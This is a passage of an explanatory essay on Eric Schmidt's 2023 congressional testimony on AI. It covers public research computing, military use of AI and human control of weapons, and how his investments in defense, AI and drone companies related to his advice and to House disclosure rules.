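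The $2.6 billion over six years that Connolly cited, or about $430 million a year, was modest compared with the industry's spending. A year's funding would have paid for two to four large language models at Schmidt's estimate of what one cost to build in early 2023, with nothing left for anyone else. Funding on that scale could let academics study and test large models and use them in science, but it would not be enough for universities to compete with the companies.

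The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in January 2024, relying partly on computing time and other help from technology companies. Researchers get access, but they are less independent of those companies than they would be with a fully public facility. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed cutting the foundation's funding while spending more on AI for defense, according to Tech Policy Press' *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Schmidt had wanted the government to fund both, and Congress could still reject the cut.

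### Watching screens and making decisions

Schmidt expected the military to use AI first for dull work. He told Greene that the military spends most of its time looking at things and trying to analyse them, and that highly trained people sat "watching dumb screens" when a computer could tell them that a tank had moved. He gave Mfume the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. He said the military would use such systems more for "sensing and analysis and not decision-making." He added that AI was not ready to make a "final life critical decision" and might never be.

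Schmidt's own account of Ukraine at the FDD event shows that analysis is harder to separate from decision than this suggests. Ukrainians could photograph a Russian tank with a phone app that recorded its location. AI then classified the picture, producing what he called "an A.I. targeting decision," and a separate group destroyed the tank. People still fired the weapon, but AI had played a large part in choosing the target.

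Schmidt also asked Burchett to imagine that North Korea attacks the United States and China stops the war, all within one millisecond. He could not see how anyone would build systems reliable enough to put in charge of a war that happens faster than people can decide, and he said, "I don't have a good solution for that." Mądry shared the worry, but was more concerned about something going wrong while countries prepared for such a war than about the war itself. When Mfume asked what frightened the witnesses most, Schmidt added that even with time to think, what a commander wants, what the machine was trained to pursue, and what society wants might all differ.

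Schmidt's wish to preserve human judgment is hard to reconcile with his main demand. The more the armed forces on each side adopt AI, the faster their systems can act and the less time anyone has to exercise that judgment. Schmidt and colleagues had faced the same difficulty in 2021. They warned that human operators could not keep up with drone swarms or AI-enabled cyberattacks without machines to help, and called facing such attacks without AI "an invitation to disaster." They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that the weapons could be lawful if they were properly designed and tested and "a human commander or operator" authorised their use. Under that standard, a person could authorise the use of a weapon without approving each target.

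By 2026 Schmidt was explicit that people would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop." He told Gardels that they would keep the central role in life-and-death decisions, but would do so by supervising the system and stepping in when something looked wrong, not necessarily by authorising each shot. He gave two reasons. The first was that jamming will cut the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that cannot then finish the attack alone is useless. The second was the "asymmetry of restraint," his term for the risk that a side whose drones wait for permission will lose to a side whose drones do not. He doubted that democracies could maintain such restraint for long, and compared the situation with the First World War, when one side's use of poison gas made it irresistible for the other to follow.

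In 2023, Schmidt's test was whether AI was reliable enough. He now expected armies to hand over more of the decision for these two reasons, whether or not AI had passed that test, and he presented this partly as a warning. His comparison with gas is less bleak than he made it sound. Most countries agreed to ban its use in war after 1918, and the main armies of the Second World War largely kept it off the battlefield, partly for fear of retaliation. But restraint would be harder to restore with drones, because they are far more useful to an army than gas was. Schmidt, who was by then involved in companies making AI-powered drones for Ukraine, said drone units had caused 96 percent of Russian casualties in March 2026.

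The military can adopt AI faster and still rely on human judgment where there is time to think, which covers most of the sensing and analysis Schmidt described in 2023. Against a swarm or a volley of missiles, people can probably keep control only by deciding beforehand where a system may fire and at what, and by being able to switch it off. This control depends on someone having foreseen the situation, and in a war lasting a millisecond, no one could switch the system off in time.

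Schmidt has always wanted a firm limit on AI's role in nuclear weapons. In 2021 he and colleagues asked the United States to affirm publicly that only people can authorise their use, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Much of this has happened. In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025 then made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*.

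Schmidt's example for Gardels was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of five American missiles was false, because a real first strike would involve hundreds. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had time to doubt his instruments partly because a country whose weapons can survive a first strike does not have to fire at once. Schmidt pointed out that AI may make such weapons vulnerable by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers. If it does, a rule that a person must decide will still apply, but that person may feel much greater pressure to decide quickly.

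For other weapons, the rules are looser. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised six weeks before the hearing, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which does not require a person to approve every strike. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasized speed. In June, Gillibrand introduced a bill to regulate the Pentagon's use of AI in autonomous and nuclear weapons and in domestic surveillance, and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to that year's NDAA, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

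An agreement with China on such weapons might ease the pressure Schmidt described, since neither side would then expect to lose by being cautious. But a promise merely to keep humans involved could mean that an officer approves each strike or that one officer watches over a thousand drones. The agreement would help only if it specified which was required and gave each side a way to check whether the other was complying.

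## How were his business interests raised?

Marjorie Taylor Greene was the only member who asked Schmidt about his own part in military AI. She read out two headlines she had found on Google. One compared AI's impact on warfare to that of nuclear weapons, and the other was "Eric Schmidt Is Building the Perfect AI War-Fighting Machine." She said this made him "the perfect person to ask" and invited him to explain.

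"Let me be clear, that's for the benefit of the United States," Schmidt replied, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. Greene said this was true only if the technology was in American hands, and he told her it would be. He then moved on to surveillance work, and Greene asked her last question about China. Neither had said what the machine was or who would make money from it.

The second headline came from *WIRED*, which had published an interview with Schmidt on 13 February. *Eric Schmidt says A.I. could be the military's new nuke* (Bove, 2023) summarised the interview for *Fortune*. Schmidt had called the military "great human beings inside a bad system" and imagined how he would build a better one: "We would just create a tech company."

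That was a thought experiment, but *WIRED* also described Istari, a real defense startup that Schmidt had backed. Will Roper, a former Air Force assistant secretary, founded it in 2022 so that engineers could design, test and even certify machines as computer models. Schmidt was its first investor, according to Defense One (2023). He and others soon put in $13 million, according to Istari Digital's *Will Roper's Istari, Inc. emerges from stealth mode to transform digital engineering*. Greene did not mention Istari, so Schmidt never had to say whether he might profit from the changes he wanted in military purchasing.

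No other member asked Schmidt about his investments, but he acknowledged ties to the industry when he spoke. While praising American technology companies to Mace, he said he was "associated with a number of them," and he thanked Congress for the CHIPS Act "on behalf of the whole industry," although he was there for a nonprofit. But in his written statement he referred only to his "time in the private sector," and a reader could easily think he had left it.

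### What was already public

In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the NSCAI. An ethics expert told CNBC that this was a conflict of interest, though a legal one. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule and noted that Congress had designed the commission to include industry executives. People from Google, Oracle and Amazon also sat on the commission.

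Schmidt's interests were unusually large. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) wrote that Schmidt's financial disclosure to the commission ran to 38 pages, far more than any other member's. Winters was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that had successfully sued the commission to open its meetings and records, but the government still withheld all 38 pages. Using other sources, Winters listed a founding investment in SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company that began inside Google's parent company; an early investment in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military; and a 20 percent stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw.

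Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin about the matter that December. Warren (2022) relied on CNBC and on Protocol, a news outlet that had examined Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors. The firm had invested in Rebellion and in Duality Technologies, which won contracts from DARPA while Schmidt chaired the NSCAI. Warren wrote that the Air Force had selected Rebellion to receive up to $950 million, but the Air Force set the same ceiling for dozens of companies and promised none of them that sum.

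Warren also wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. Bove attributed the whole amount to Schmidt personally, which seems to be a mistake.

The letter also raised an older complaint. ProPublica had reported in 2019 that Google won a $17 million Pentagon subcontract for image recognition a year after Schmidt's seat on the Defense Innovation Board let him see how the department used such services. The work was for Project Maven, the programme Schmidt cited to Mfume at the hearing. He did not mention that Google had worked on it while he was still chairman of its parent company.

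Warren called Schmidt's position "a clear conflict of interest," though her press release, *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022), described only contracts that "may have created" one. She asked whether the Pentagon had ever excused him from ethics rules, and whether it had told him to sell his stake in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI, or to stand aside from decisions that affected the company. She asked for answers by 17 January 2023, seven weeks before the hearing.

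The law that Warren cited bars part-time government advisers from working on any "particular matter" that affects their own finances. A decision about one company's contract is clearly a particular matter. A call for more federal spending on AI research, like the NSCAI's, is much broader and would usually be legal under this law, even if many of the adviser's companies stood to gain.

Schmidt's spokesperson said that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" and had volunteered his time under presidents of both parties. This may well be true, but it does not address the complaint that the public could not see his disclosures. He had declared his stake in Beacon to the government, for example, but Warren wrote that nobody had publicly connected it with his work on the boards until CNBC did. She wanted a law requiring agencies to publish ethics information about their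 advisers, including which matters they had to stay out of.

### What House witnesses have to disclose

Congressional witnesses face lighter rules than government advisers. Witnesses who do not speak for a government must file a "Truth in Testimony" disclosure with their written statement. They must list any federal grants and contracts from the past three years, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing. They must also say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organization with an interest in that subject. The committee must publish the disclosure no later than a day after the witness appears.

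The rule does not require witnesses to disclose what they own, so someone with a large stake in a defense company but no formal role there can leave the company out entirely. A director has to name the company but does not have to give the size of the stake. The question about contracts covers only the witness and the entity the witness represents. Schmidt represented the SCSP, so he would not have had to list Rebellion's contracts with the Air Force.

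In his *Witness Disclosure Requirement* for the hearing on China that May, Schmidt reported no related federal contracts or foreign government payments for himself or the SCSP. He wrote that he had "numerous investments," some of them through funds that other people managed, and that he was a director, officer or adviser of companies "including but not limited to" Hillspire (which manages his family's money), SandboxAQ, Rebellion Defense and the data company Civis Analytics. He also listed several charities. He gave no amounts, and the phrase "including but not limited to" means the list of companies may be incomplete.

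That was still far more than he told the subcommittee aloud in March. The same House rule applied then, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2021) quotes it. Schmidt's form for 8 March does not seem to be easily available, though he may still have filed one. It may have differed from the later form, because witnesses have to name organizations with an interest in the subject of the particular hearing, and the select committee on China added its own questions.

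### How his advice compared with his holdings

Schmidt's advice and his investments clearly overlapped. It is much harder to show that the investments influenced the advice.

The overlap is clearest in defense, where Schmidt wanted the military to change how it bought software and had money in two young companies that hoped to sell it software. Roper described Istari's aim to Defense One as "making hardware act like software." Istari Digital says it has since won a $15 million Air Force contract, and ExecutiveGov reported that Schmidt publicly called the project "an exciting opportunity." MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force and Istari Digital unveil Industry Øne* describes another program, in which Istari coordinates engineering data among 15 organizations, including Lockheed Martin.

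None of this links the contracts to his testimony. Mądry made much the same complaint about the Pentagon, and a person could believe it without owning shares in Istari. Schmidt may also have invested in such companies because he already thought the military needed them, although the investment might then make it harder for him to change his mind.

His advice on regulation received less attention, but it was relevant to more of his holdings, because strict rules would probably raise costs for most AI developers. Anthropic named Schmidt as an investor when it announced its first large funding round in May 2021. At the hearing, he said that competitors to the existing language models would emerge "in the next month or two," and Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, six days later. He did not tell members that he had invested in one of the companies whose models they were thinking of regulating.

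Winters noted that the SCSP had published a blog post linking protective AI regulation to "virtue signaling." Schmidt had said in December 2021 that the country should wait "until something bad happens" before deciding how to regulate AI. But he had moved towards stricter rules by the time he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, so his investments did not keep his views from changing.

The main source on Schmidt's chip interests is *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, which the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published in July 2023, four months after the hearing. It found that the Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in chip companies including TSMC, Micron and Nvidia. Tomorrow Ventures, an investment firm Schmidt had founded, held nearly a million shares in another chip company, Navitas. Schmidt also chaired Steel Perlot, which helped fund a semiconductor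 startup less than three weeks after President Biden signed the CHIPS Act.

Schmidt had also helped to bring the law about. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said in 2019 that Schmidt had given him input on an early proposal, and Schumer and Ro Khanna introduced the bill that grew out of it. In July 2022 Schmidt called the legislation "vital" in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* that did not mention his financial interest. He and his wife had given Schumer and Khanna the maximum donation in three of the previous four election cycles. Khanna questioned Schmidt at the March hearing, and neither man mentioned the donations. They were legal, though, and Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, had other reasons to support the chip industry.

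TSMC and Micron later won grants of more than $6 billion each under the CHIPS Act, so companies in the foundation's portfolio benefited from a law that Schmidt had promoted. But the foundation is a charity and cannot simply pass its gains to him, and many large investors own shares in the same companies. He also praised export controls, which reduced Nvidia's sales in China and would have been an odd policy to support if he had been trying to enrich the foundation.

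The watchdog group also pointed to America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund that hoped to attract government money. An official at Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had set it up, and an early press release listed Schmidt among its directors and main funders. The fund replied that it had not applied for or received CHIPS Act money. It also said it had not lobbied for the law, although it paid a law firm at least $140,000 in lobbying fees in 2022.

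The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) reported that another of Schmidt's foundations put nearly $17 million in 2019 into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm. Hillhouse's holdings included Baidu, whose language model Schmidt cited at the hearing. The foundation, which also pays for the SCSP, still had over $16 million in the fund, according to its latest tax filing at the time. The SCSP declined to comment.

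This investment gave Schmidt no obvious reason to urge the United States to beat China, because American success could reduce the investment's value. The criticism is that he did not act on his own warnings. He might have answered that a small stake in a rival's industry is a normal way to spread risk, or that he saw China as a competitor, not an enemy, as he told a former Chinese deputy foreign minister in Beijing in November 2019.

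According to emails that the watchdog group obtained, an employee of Schmidt Futures asked the NSCAI's government staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet on that trip "in a personal capacity." A research director said they would be happy to help, and the Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing. Federal rules bar part-time government advisers from having subordinates do private work on official time. The emails do not show what the staff eventually recommended, or that Schmidt made the request himself. But they concern the use of public staff, which his investment disclosures would not have covered.

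### From investor to chief executive

Schmidt has since moved from investing in such companies to running one. In March 2025 he took a controlling stake in Relativity Space, a California rocket company, and became its chief executive. A month later, he told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that AI data centers would need enormous amounts of electricity. He later confirmed that he wanted to use Relativity to put data centers in orbit.

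He also had a drone company, Swift Beat, which agreed in July 2025 to make hundreds of thousands of drones for Ukraine. Another of his ventures, Project Eagle, developed Merops, a system that uses small drones to shoot down attack drones such as the Russian Shahed. Poland and Romania began to deploy it that November.

The SCSP has given Schmidt a platform in Washington. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, described the group's free exhibition there, where Lockheed Martin, Tesla and OpenAI showed their products to officials and officers. Schmidt, still the SCSP's chair and main funder, said in his speech that he would build an army around two layers of drones, one to watch and one to bomb, and protect American forces with defensive swarms. He said that many of the companies that wanted to build such things were "here at our show," and that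 he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to their industry. Goldman reported no mention of Schmidt's own drone companies.

Schmidt's remarks in his 2026 interview with Gardels match his business interests more closely than any he made in 2023. He said that in future, armies would send in robots first and humans last. He also compared Shahed and Patriot production, which is an argument for buying cheap interceptors like the ones his company makes.

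His business in Ukraine has given him knowledge as well as a financial interest. In a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2025), he said he had been many times to the area around Pokrovsk, near the front line, and that Ukraine aimed to build 10 million drones that year. Congress has good reason to want advice from someone who has seen so much of the war, provided it knows what he sells. If he testified about drones for the SCSP today, House rules would require him to name the drone companies he helps to run, but not to list their government contracts.
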